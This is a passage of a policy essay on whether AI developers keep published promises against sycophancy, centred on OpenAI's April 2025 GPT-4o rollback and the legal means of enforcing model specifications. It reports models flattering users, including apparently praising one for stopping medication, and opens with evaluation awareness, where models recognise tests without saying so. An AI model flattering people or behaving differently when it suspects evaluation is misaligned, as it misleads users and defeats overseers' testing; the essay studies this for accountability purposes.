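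Evaluation awareness is harder to deal with, because a more realistic test may not remove it. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but mentioned this in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor had identified 72% and mentioned it in 11%. A tester who searches the answers for remarks such as "this looks like a test" would therefore miss most cases. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports more broadly that its pre-release tests indicate a weakening of several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor.

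A model that recognises a test won't necessarily behave differently, and a question about a café budget is harder to recognise as a test than the elaborate scenarios researchers use to tempt a model into sabotage. Using real messages, as Moore and colleagues did, should also help. But outsiders have few real messages and, unlike the developer, can't look inside a proprietary model for signs of suspicion.

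An outside audit is better at showing that a developer has broken its promise not to flatter than at showing that it has kept it. If a model is franker when it suspects a test, a low rate of flattery in the audit may be misleading. But a model that flatters people even during a test probably does so in ordinary use too.

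## What breaking the promise has cost

An audit showing that a model flatters people deters its developer only if the resulting damage exceeds what the developer gained from the flattery. The best-documented case for comparing the damage with the gains is the GPT-4o episode of April 2025. OpenAI released a very sycophantic model ten weeks after publishing a rule against sycophancy, admitted the fault within days, and then explained in unusual detail how it had happened.

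### From the February rule to the April rollback

OpenAI published the version of its Model Spec containing "Don't be sycophantic" on 12 February 2025. According to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, the first sign of trouble came in March. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other company leaders began receiving emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Altman asked colleagues to look into it.

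OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT over Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April. Altman announced that it improved "both intelligence and personality". The Star's *Sam Altman admitted that ChatGPT has become 'annoying.’ Here’s why* (2025) reports that on Friday he agreed with a user who complained that the model had been "feeling very yes-man like lately", and said he would fix it.

Over the weekend people posted examples, including some they had provoked on purpose. One user asked about a business selling literal "shit on a stick", and ChatGPT called the idea genius. Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* (2025) describes a screenshot in which ChatGPT seemed to tell a user it was proud of them for coming off their medication. On Sunday Altman wrote that the last couple of updates had made the model "too sycophant-y and annoying".

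Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt as a stopgap. In *7 posts tagged “sycophancy”*, Willison compared leaked copies of the old and new prompts. The old one told ChatGPT to match the user's "vibe", and the new one told it to be direct and avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". OpenAI later said that the old wording hadn't caused the problem. On Monday 28 April it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

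OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a short account published just after the rollback, blamed the model's sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback. Willison called it "relatively thin". OpenAI published a much longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May, and Willison compared it to a good engineering report on an outage.

### Why the model flattered and why OpenAI released it

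During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores a model's replies by combining several signals, such as whether they are correct, follow the Model Spec and are liked by users. The April update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

A new signal can do this even if the old one stays in place. Suppose the main signal scores a candid reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while users' clicks score them 0.4 and 0.9. If the main signal makes up 90% of the total score, the candid reply gets 0.76 and the flattering one 0.54, so training favours candour. If each signal makes up half, the candid reply gets 0.60 and the flattering one 0.70. The flattering reply scores higher once the main signal's share drops below 62.5%.

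This may also explain why each change looked beneficial to OpenAI on its own. If three changes each took 15 percentage points off the main signal's share, any two would leave it at 70%, and training would still favour candour. All three would leave it at 55%, and training would favour flattery.

OpenAI then had several chances to notice. Its automated tests generally gave good results, but none of its pre-launch tests measured sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their behaviour with other users'. Four employees told the Times that one candidate version, known internally as HH, stood out because people preferred its replies and were more likely to return to it daily.

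Finally, staff who specialise in the model's behaviour talked to it, an exercise they call a "vibe check", and some said it felt slightly off. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update because of these impressions, even though its tests and its users both favoured it. It released HH, and a week later said this was "the wrong call".

The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says its testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. Three employees told the Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the team discussed the problem informally but never put it in a test report. But if the employees are right, OpenAI's managers had more reason to expect a breach than the company's account implies.

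A forum post, *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users instead of helping them*, argues that A/B tests can act as a kind of training. If a developer makes many versions and releases only those that bring users back, it selects for whatever brings them back. So even if OpenAI had never used the thumbs-up data in training, it could still have picked the most flattering candidate to release.

### What OpenAI promised afterwards

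OpenAI made about a dozen promises in its two accounts. The most important was to treat behaviour problems, including deception, unreliability and personality, as grounds to block a launch. It promised to do this based on testers' impressions "even when metrics like A/B testing look good", the situation it faced in April. The table lists the promises specific enough to check and what OpenAI has done publicly since.

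| Promise | Public evidence by late 2026 | Kept? |
|---|---|---|
| Let users choose among several default personalities | ChatGPT offers a choice of styles, with controls for warmth and enthusiasm | Yes |
| Make sycophancy tests part of the launch process | The GPT-5 system card gave sycophancy scores, but the GPT-6 Astra card gave none | Yes for GPT-5, unclear since |
| Better evaluate how well models follow the Model Spec | OpenAI published a test with 596 prompts in 2026 | Yes, though few of the prompts concern flattery |
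| Announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations | OpenAI publishes release notes, but outsiders can't easily tell what the notes leave out | At least partly |
| Let volunteers try some models in an "alpha" phase before launch | OpenAI said only that it planned this "in some cases" | Too vague to judge |
| Block launches over behaviour problems | Outsiders rarely see the internal reviews | Unknown |

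OpenAI's record is best where customers can see the result. Anyone who opens ChatGPT can check whether it offers a choice of personalities. But the public may never hear about it if OpenAI blocks a flattering model or overrules its testers again. In 2025 people learned about the testers' doubts because OpenAI disclosed them and employees later talked to reporters.

Some promises were too vague to test. OpenAI said it was "exploring" ways to bring democratic feedback into ChatGPT's default behaviour, which commits it to almost nothing. It also promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. It used sycophancy scores as a reward when training GPT-5, which fits that promise, but it hasn't said how heavily it weighted them against signals of what users like.

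In July 2025 a group of former US government technologists reviewed OpenAI's response in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025). They found that OpenAI had published no technical details of its fixes and hadn't arranged for independent verification. OpenAI partly addressed the first criticism in the GPT-5 system card the following month, but it ran the tests reported there itself, so they weren't independent.

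### Looking for a loss

The episode embarrassed OpenAI. Journalists covered it widely, including Nolan (2025) in Fortune, in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will fix ChatGPT’s ‘annoying’ new personality*. Teams that worked on ChatGPT spent the Monday in an improvised war room. A 2026 forum post, *OpenAI’s myopia just keeps causing alignment problems*, still puts GPT-4o first in a list of three failures by the company. The writer later told readers to discount most of the post's argument, so it is evidence only that critics still remember the episode.

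A loss of business is much harder to find. When OpenAI rolled back the update, it said 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. By November 2025, the figure was 800 million and the company was valued at $500 billion, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Neither they nor OpenAI's two accounts give figures for cancelled subscriptions, lost revenue or business customers who left. Georgetown Law mentions that many safety researchers had quit OpenAI, but they left in the year before the update, so it can't have been the cause.

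Business customers may have had little reason to react. OpenAI describes the update as a change to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, so a hospital that built its own tool on OpenAI's models might never have seen the flattery. The hospital would also have had little time to switch suppliers, because OpenAI withdrew the update within a week.

However, the growth in users doesn't prove that the breach lost ChatGPT no users. Without the episode, it might have reached, for example, 820 million users instead of 800 million. Estimating the loss would require a similar product that grew under the same conditions but had no such episode. ChatGPT's competitors released new models and features during those months, so a difference in growth could have many causes.

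OpenAI has better data than anyone else. It could compare the users who received HH in the A/B test with those who didn't, to see which group used ChatGPT more in the following months. This would measure how people respond to a flattering model, but not the damage to OpenAI's reputation, because people in both groups could read the same news.

Even a clear fall in users wouldn't show that the broken promise had mattered, because people who found ChatGPT annoying might have complained just as loudly if OpenAI had never written a rule against flattery. A better test would compare OpenAI with a developer whose model flattered people as badly but which had published no such rule. Georgetown Law compared OpenAI's conduct with the wording of the Model Spec, so at least some critics held the company to its text, but there is no evidence of how many customers had read it.

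### Whether users prefer to be flattered

The A/B test suggests that breaking the promise can bring in business, but OpenAI never published the size of the effect. The best public measurement is in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026).

Cheng and colleagues first measured how often 11 models endorse what a user has done or plans to do. On ordinary requests for advice, people endorsed the action 39% of the time, and the models about 48 percentage points more often. The team also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. In all 2,000, other users had decided that they were. The models sided with the poster 51% of the time on average. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* reports a range from 18% for Gemini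 to 79% for Qwen.

Three experiments followed, with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes taken from the forum and read a reply that either took their side or said they were wrong. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own, such as leaving someone out of an event, and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. Half of the chatbots in effect supported the user's side and half opposed it, and participants were assigned to them at random.

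The table compares average ratings from people who received agreement with those from people who received disagreement. Most ratings were on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Rating | Imagined dispute (804 people) | Real conflict (800 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | 62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | 28% lower | 10% lower |
| Quality of the replies | 9% higher | 9% higher |
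| Likelihood of using the model again for similar questions | 13% higher | 13% higher |
| Trust in the model's ability | 6% higher | 8% higher |
| Trust in the model's integrity | 6% higher | 9% higher |

The last row is the hardest to reconcile with the idea of a reputational bond, because people trusted the flattering model more, and thought it more honest, after a conversation in which it had simply taken their side.

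In the remaining experiment, with 801 people, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. Participants trusted the reply less when they thought an AI had written it, but a reply that agreed with them swayed their judgment just as much. So a general warning that ChatGPT is only a machine probably wouldn't help users resist flattery.

The 13% increase is in ratings, not in the number of customers. In the live conversations it was a difference of about 0.6 points on the seven-point scale. Cheng and colleagues asked participants what they intended to do but didn't follow them to see whether they came back. The participants had also had only one conversation, and someone who enjoys being told she is right may tire of it within a few days.

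The comparison may also exaggerate the appeal of flattery. In the study's preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that they told one live chatbot to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". A good adviser would often fall somewhere between the two. For the café owner, the experiment is like comparing an assistant that praises her budget with one that condemns it. A candid assistant would praise her supplier contracts and ask about the rent, and she might like it nearly as much as the flatterer.

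Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral comparison, because people tended to read neutral replies as agreement. They conclude that market forces alone are unlikely to solve the problem, and call for audits of models' behaviour before release. The evidence that people prefer flattery is good, since the preference appeared in all three experiments and in OpenAI's own test. The evidence is weaker on how much business a developer would lose if its model were tactfully honest.

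The Decoder reports that Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft manager, said developers had deliberately trained models to be sycophantic after users reacted badly to honest assessments of their personalities. It also reports that Anthropic analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude and found that users had at first given good ratings to some conversations that undermined their judgment.

### The customers who wanted GPT-4o back

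In August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5, which was less sycophantic, and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu. Complaints filled the ChatGPT forum on Reddit almost immediately, according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*. Users organised on X under the hashtag #Keep4o, and VentureBeat reports that some had formed strong emotional bonds with GPT-4o. OpenAI gave in within 24 hours because so many paying customers had asked for the model back, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*.

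These people weren't necessarily asking for flattery. Some complained that the change had disrupted their work. OpenAI (2026) later said that subscribers wanted more time to move projects such as creative brainstorming, and that they preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth. An assistant can be warm without agreeing with everything. Cheng and colleagues separated the two by writing each reply in both a friendly and a neutral style. In that experiment, agreement affected whether people wanted to use the model again, but friendliness had no clear effect.

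In October Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, told all OpenAI employees that the company faced the greatest competitive pressure it had ever seen, and that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that a linked memo included a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI says that feedback from GPT-4o's admirers "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

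On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would permanently remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. By then only 0.1% of users chose it each day. Fortune (2026) estimated that this was about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users, and reported that they found GPT-5.2 colder than GPT-4o. If GPT-4o was available only to paying customers, the 0.1% figure understates their loyalty to it. For example, if one user in 20 paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of subscribers.

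The campaigners accused OpenAI of breaking a promise. According to ITPro, Altman had assured users after the August protests about how the company would handle any later retirement. The #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) complained that OpenAI had failed to give "plenty of notice" and called the decision a "calculated breach of trust". OpenAI had given users 15 days' notice. So the customers who most visibly tried to hold OpenAI to its word in 2026 wanted it to keep its model most notorious for flattery. They had succeeded in August, when many paying customers complained at once, but OpenAI ignored them in February, when few people still used the model.

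### What this does to the honesty condition

Customers' taste for flattery mainly raises g, the term in the honesty condition for the extra profit from flattering. In Ruth's case g was 5, and a 5.6% chance of exposure was enough to keep her honest. If flattery also brings customers back more often and g rises to 8, the chance has to be at least 8.9%.

It can also lower p, the profit that depends on trust, because customers who like being flattered may stay after reading that the assistant flatters people. If half the profit at risk comes from such customers, p falls from 10 to 5, and the developer stays honest only if the chance of exposure is at least 17.8%, more than three times the original figure.

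Exposure may become less likely because users who enjoy the advice don't report it. In the preprint, people described the agreeable and disagreeable chatbots as objective and fair about equally often.

The reaction in August 2025 suggests that the gain also depends on what customers are used to. A developer that has flattered people for a year risks losing existing customers if it stops, so it may give up more than if it had never flattered them and had only missed out on the extra users flattery might have attracted.

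OpenAI's explanation, that it paid too much attention to short-term feedback, offers some hope. If it is true, flattery may please people at first and drive them away later. A developer would then gain little from flattery over several years, or even lose by it, and a patient one would avoid it without any promise. People who were free to use HH as they liked turned against it within days, which supports this. But they were reacting to absurd praise, and a model that merely left out an unwelcome fact might keep its users happy for much longer.

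### Whether the public rule sped up the correction

OpenAI corrected HH quickly, even though its own data, including an A/B test, showed that users liked it. It changed the system prompt within three days of starting the release and had restored the earlier model within about five. It called sycophancy "something the Model Spec explicitly discourages" and admitted that its tests had been too weak to catch it, rather than defending the update as what customers wanted.

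The rule probably made that defence harder to use. It also gave staff a standard to appeal to, since OpenAI says the people who carry out vibe checks have "internalized the Model Spec". Those staff lost the argument before the launch, but when complaints arrived, the company could look for the cause without first debating whether flattery was a fault.

The version that OpenAI restored, known internally as GG, dated from late March. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it was sycophantic too, and Altman's remark about "the last couple of" updates had covered it. OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have meant losing improvements in mathematics, science and coding. The same rule applied to both versions, but OpenAI withdrew only the one that the public had mocked.

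Public ridicule therefore seems to have mattered more than the rule in deciding which version OpenAI withdrew. The comparison is imperfect because GG was presumably less sycophantic than HH and OpenAI had more to lose by withdrawing it. But people continued to be harmed in the following months. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, though not all of them can be attributed to flattery or to GG. Families have since sued OpenAI, and the courts may penalize the company even though its customers did not.

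The rule may also have had a slower effect. After critics faulted OpenAI's first explanation, the company published a much fuller one within days. It then built the sycophancy tests whose absence had embarrassed it, and its later models scored lower for sycophancy. OpenAI had been working on such tests before April, so it might have made these changes anyway, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the episode convinced the company to speed up the work.

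### How companies kept an earlier set of promises

One episode at one company is a small sample, but researchers have also measured how well 16 AI developers documented keeping another set of voluntary promises. The White House obtained these eight commitments, on matters such as safety testing, security and public reporting, from 15 companies in 2023 and from Apple in July 2024. The companies faced no penalty for ignoring them, and nobody set up a system to monitor what they did.

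In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has outsiders test its models for dangerous behaviour. They looked for answers in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored each company on every question. They agreed in about 76% of the 480 cases, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

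The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the files that would let a thief run a company's model, with an average of 17% and 11 companies scoring zero.

A company with a low score may still have kept its promises. Wang and colleagues gave points only for public evidence, and a company may have good reasons not to describe its defences against theft. Some high scores are also misleading. Companies did best on labelling AI-generated sound and images, but several of them made no such products and passed automatically. Meta earned a point for protecting children because it works with child-safety groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

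The scores also don't show that the promises changed anything. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that signed two months later, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's ordinary business already fitted the commitments better. As with ChatGPT's user numbers, measuring any effect would require knowing what the companies would have done if they had promised nothing.

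All 16 companies reported what their models can do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces, since a company has to describe a model's abilities to sell it. But even OpenAI, the top scorer, failed the question on reporting its models' limitations. Four months after the cut-off, OpenAI released HH, then apologized and promised to start explaining the known limitations of its updates.

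## When the law can enforce a published statement

OpenAI's customers did little visible damage to the company over GPT-4o, but a court or regulator can penalize a company even if every customer stays. In one version of Ruth's case, flattery earned her 5 and exposure would cost her only 9 in future profit, so even a 50% chance of exposure didn't keep her honest. A legal penalty of 1 after every exposure would be just enough to change that. If only one exposure in ten led to a penalty, it would have to be 10, twice what she gained by flattering.

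American law forbids companies from making misleading statements, but no general law forbids their products from flattering people. A developer's legal risk therefore depends heavily on what kind of statement it has made.

### The test for a deceptive statement

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". Only the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can enforce it, so users can't sue under Section 5, although many states have similar laws that allow private suits. Under a policy statement that the agency still applies (FTC, 1983), a statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect which products they buy or how they use them. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the statement misled anyone. Sayyed (2026) points out in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade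 Commission's Proposed Policy Statement* that the company's motive is also irrelevant.

The easiest kind of statement to enforce is an advertisement saying that a new model is less flattering than the last one. OpenAI came close to this in August 2025, when it wrote in a blog post that GPT-5 showed significant progress in reducing sycophancy compared with GPT-4o (Fortune, 2025). This is an express claim about a feature the company can measure. The FTC presumes that express claims are material, on the theory that companies don't advertise features nobody wants. It also expects a company to have a reasonable basis for such a claim, and OpenAI could point to the results in its GPT-5 system card.

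A developer with good test results could still be liable, because researchers disagree about what counts as sycophancy. Under the FTC's policy, if a claim has two reasonable meanings and one of them is false, the seller is liable for the false one. Suppose a developer trains its model to stand by the facts and advertises it as less flattering, but the model still takes the user's side in every quarrel. Many customers would understand the advertisement to cover quarrels. The FTC brought a similar case against Workado, which advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the FTC, Workado had developed the tool for academic writing, and it was right only 53% of the time on general text.

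A number in a system card, such as OpenAI's figure for the fall in sycophancy between GPT-4o and GPT-5, is also a statement of fact. Outsiders can't check a figure that comes from private conversations, but the FTC can demand a company's records. The FTC could act if a developer invented such a figure, or perhaps if it ran five tests and published only the most favorable result. An accurate figure from a narrow test is harder to challenge, because the FTC judges a claim from the viewpoint of its intended audience, and a hospital's purchasing staff would probably read how the developer ran the test.

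The rule "Don't be sycophantic" in a specification is the hardest to enforce. It states an aim, so a flattering reply doesn't make it false, and OpenAI warns readers that its models don't always comply. Some specification language may also be puffery, the legal term for boasts that ordinary consumers don't take seriously. Sayyed counts marketing lines such as "Meet your thinking partner" as puffery. The FTC's policy covers opinions that the speaker doesn't honestly hold, so the agency could still bring a case if a developer never held the aim it published. But the FTC would need evidence such as a manager's instruction to make the model more flattering. Public evidence about GPT-4o suggests that OpenAI's managers misjudged a warning, which isn't enough to show that they never meant the rule.

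OpenAI's warning protects the specification better than it would protect an advertisement. Under the FTC's policy, fine print may not correct a misleading headline, so a developer couldn't excuse a false claim on its home page by pointing to a caveat in a long document elsewhere.

Specifications also contain statements about the developer's own conduct, such as OpenAI's commitment not to use system messages in ChatGPT to intentionally compromise objectivity. These resemble privacy policies, which companies also write for themselves and which the FTC has enforced for decades. In 2014, it settled with Snapchat over the company's assurances that messages would disappear, when recipients could save them in several ways. A developer that broke its commitment on system messages would be in a similar position, although the FTC would have to prove intent because the commitment covers only intentional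 compromises.

The FTC also considers reputation when deciding which cases to bring. If a product is cheap, easy to judge and frequently bought, the agency looks closely before suing, because a seller who wants repeat customers has little reason to mislead them. Sayyed argues that many AI services fit this description, since people can compare them side by side and researchers quickly publish benchmark results, though he accepts that some outputs are harder to evaluate. Flattery is one of them. The café owner who believes her budget is excellent has no reason to compare assistants, so the argument for leaving flattery to the market is weak.

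### What regulators have done

State attorneys general have taken up sycophancy more directly than the FTC. In December 2025, 42 of them wrote to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025). They asked for safety testing, recall procedures and clear warnings, with commitments by 16 January 2026. According to the law firm Fox Rothschild (2025), the attorneys general call sycophantic and delusional outputs "dark patterns", meaning designs that manipulate users. They said such outputs might break existing state laws, including duties to warn users and to avoid marketing defective products. On this theory, a company could be liable for flattery even if it had never promised to avoid it.

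Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states sued on 14 October. Six of the nine had signed the letter. The main charge in the October suits is that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). The states also accuse OpenAI of falsely presenting its product as "trustworthy and reliable". They cite the models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI manipulated users to increase engagement and build dependency.

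The states are therefore trying to hold OpenAI mainly to its public assurances about safety. "Trustworthy and reliable" is much vaguer than the Model Spec's rule against sycophancy, and OpenAI could argue that the phrase is puffery. But parents are far more likely to have seen such assurances than to have read the Model Spec, which helps the states argue that the assurances affected parents' decisions.

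The FTC has so far done more to gather information about chatbots than to punish flattery. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and xAI, to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children. It can demand such information for a study without accusing anyone of breaking the law.

In July 2026 the FTC proposed a broader theory of deception in its draft *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit (2026) explains that the draft targets companies that market a model as giving the best possible answer but deliberately design it to favour some other objective without telling users. The draft excuses errors caused by technical limits. The FTC's examples concern political ideology, but the theory would also seem to cover a developer that secretly traded accuracy for user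 engagement.

If a model learned flattery by accident from users' ratings, the developer could call it a technical limitation. That defence would be weaker if the developer knew about the problem and released the model because users kept coming back. In *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026), the law firm ZwillGen raises the opposite difficulty. A developer has to steer a model away from flattery, and the draft doesn't make clear whether this counts as improving accuracy or overriding what the user wanted. ZwillGen would prefer the FTC to ask what a company claimed and whether it had evidence for it.

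Moriarty (2026), in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*, notes that the draft covers claims about models, not the claims models make. But the draft finds implied promises in general marketing. Moriarty thinks a future commission could use the same reasoning to protect other expectations, such as that an assistant recommends products with only the user's interests in mind. Protecting an expectation of candid feedback wouldn't be a large step further. But the draft creates no new legal duties. Public comments closed on 31 July, and Digital Policy Alert's *Policy statement addressing suppression of accuracy in artificial intelligence systems* (2026) lists the FTC as still processing them.

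### Raine v. OpenAI and the Model Spec

Families have also sued OpenAI. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old, died by suicide in April 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT. That October, his parents amended their complaint to include the Model Spec. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Relaxed Self-Harm Safeguards Before Suicide, Suit Says* (2025) reports their allegation that OpenAI had revised it to take suicide and self-harm off a list. The family cites two versions, according to Particle's *Family's Amended Suit Says OpenAI Weakened ChatGPT Self-Harm Rules Before Teen's Death*. Under the May 2024 version, the assistant was not supposed to quit conversations about suicidal thoughts, while the February 2025 version treated self-harm as a "risky situation" requiring extra care. OpenAI disputes the allegations and defends its safeguards.

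In the February 2025 version, OpenAI also told its assistant not to be sycophantic. The family alleges that the Spec itself became less safe, and uses its dated versions as evidence of what OpenAI decided and when. They aren't suing OpenAI for breaking the Spec. The *First Amended Complaint* includes claims for defective design, failure to warn, negligence and violation of California's unfair competition law. For the first three, the court must consider whether the product was unreasonably dangerous or the company was careless, and a company can lose on those grounds without having promised anything.

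A published rule against flattery could still help someone bringing such a claim. It suggests that the developer knew flattery could do harm and thought it could be reduced. If the developer then released a flattering model without testing for the problem, a jury might find that careless. This probably wouldn't help the café owner, because American courts generally don't allow product liability claims for purely financial losses. To recover savings she lost on the café, she would need to base her claim on a misleading statement or some other ground.

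KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco* reported on the families' cases on 1 December 2026, when no court had yet decided whether OpenAI was liable. California's courts have grouped many of the private suits under one judge. Nine states are suing separately, so different courts may reach different answers about the same product.

### What the frontier AI laws leave out

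Several new laws require the largest developers to publish safety information or give it to regulators. The main purpose of these laws is to prevent catastrophes, so they mostly don't cover flattery.

| Law or code | Main duties | Ordinary flattery |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 15 days | Outside |
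| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours | Outside |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Similar duties, with annual independent audits from 2028 | Outside |
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | Submit specifications to the EU's AI Office and manage systemic risks | Mostly outside |

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Slightly worse advice from a model across a million separate conversations wouldn't meet that definition, even if the total loss was enormous.

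SB 53 prohibits large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about whether they are following their own published safety frameworks, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. The state can penalise developers that break this rule. A legislature could apply the same rule to model specifications without deciding how any model should behave.

The EU Code comes closer because it covers specifications directly. Chan explains that providers submit them to the AI Office under Measure 7.1. Google has signed the Code, so the regulator should receive a specification for Gemini even if the public doesn't. Providers may also have to document how well their models follow the parts related to systemic risks, including harmful manipulation. Using flattery to change the political views of millions of people might count as harmful manipulation, but overpraising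 users' poems almost certainly wouldn't. Because the specification goes to a regulator, customers can't use it to decide which assistant to trust.

### Government contracts and share sales

A government agency that buys a model can demand a contract, which ordinary readers of a specification don't have. Chan reports that a 2025 executive order requires language models bought by federal agencies to be "truthful in responding to user prompts seeking factual information or analysis" and open about ideological judgments. Vendors can meet the second requirement by disclosing documents such as specifications or test results. The order also requires agencies to make a vendor pay for removing its model if they cancel the contract because the model didn't comply.

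The rules' truthfulness requirement could cover the simplest promise about flattery, that a model won't change the facts it gives to suit how someone phrases a question. If an official asks whether a bridge is safe and gets a more reassuring answer because she sounds hopeful, the model isn't being truthful. But Chan notes that the rules cover only truthfulness and ideological neutrality, so a model could praise every memo the official writes without breaking them.

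Investors can also sue over false statements, and Anthropic became more exposed to such suits when it filed to sell shares to the public in 2026. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in a public offering can sue if the registration document contains a false statement of material fact, usually without having to prove that the company meant to deceive them. For statements elsewhere, such as in a blog post, the main fraud rule requires proof of intent or recklessness.

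An investor would have trouble suing over the constitution itself. Hewlett-Packard shareholders sued over the company's ethics code after its chief executive resigned over breaches of it. In 2017 a federal appeals court ruled against them, reasoning that such a code expresses aspirations and doesn't promise that everyone will live up to them. Anthropic's constitution looks even safer from such a suit because it includes a warning that Claude may fall short of it. Anthropic would face much greater legal risk if it stated in the filing that sycophancy was falling when its tests showed it rising.

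Even then, investors could recover only what they lost on the shares, and the company could reduce the award by showing that the price fell for another reason. If the share price didn't react to the news that Claude was more flattering than advertised, investors would recover little. Securities law can therefore do little to create a reputational loss, though it can add to one that investors already care about.

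### Whether liability would silence developers

A developer might respond to all this by publishing less. A cautious lawyer will often recommend this if penalties apply to false statements but not to silence. The Raine family could point to particular revisions of the Model Spec because OpenAI had published and dated them, while a company that keeps its rules private gives its critics less to quote. Chan's worry about vaguer specifications applies here too, and developers might leave out difficult rules altogether.

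The danger is smaller for statements of aim, because deception law treats them leniently. A developer that honestly tries to reduce flattery and admits that it sometimes fails has little to fear from the FTC. Secrecy also offers limited protection in a product liability case, because the family's lawyers can usually obtain internal rules and emails through the court. Chan adds that developers could work on a difficult behaviour privately and describe their efforts publicly once they succeed, although customers would have no promise in the meantime.

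The objection is stronger for test results, because nobody requires developers to publish a sycophancy rate. Motive doesn't matter under Section 5, so a developer might worry about being sued over an honest mistake in its scoring. A good-faith exception like the one in SB 53 would reduce that worry, and a duty to publish would stop developers from avoiding liability by saying nothing. The law would also have to specify the test, or developers could comply by choosing an easy one.

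### Whether governments would choose the values

If courts and regulators start to enforce specifications, politicians may also want to write them. McMullan and Frazier (2026), in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?*, think this is likely because a specification influences everything a developer does later in training, and because it is written in ordinary English, which a legislator's staff could edit. They imagine a law that requires every specification to forbid "wokeness" and every developer to certify its model as biased or unbiased. They think this law would probably violate the First Amendment, which protects companies' speech as well as individuals'.

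Opponents of the FTC's draft see a similar threat. The digital rights group EFF (2026) argues that the agency would judge which AI answers are accurate enough, and that the draft's vagueness would let officials pressure developers informally. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, treats OpenAI's decision to make GPT-4o less agreeable as an editorial choice. If courts agree, even a law requiring assistants to flatter people less might be open to challenge.

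Enforcing a developer's own words avoids much of this problem. As Sayyed puts it, liability for deception depends on a mismatch between what a company says and what it does, so the company remains free to choose both its words and its conduct. An assistant could flatter everybody as long as its developer clearly disclosed it. This argument works best for express promises, because a regulator that finds an implied promise in a slogan has more room to decide what the company should have meant.

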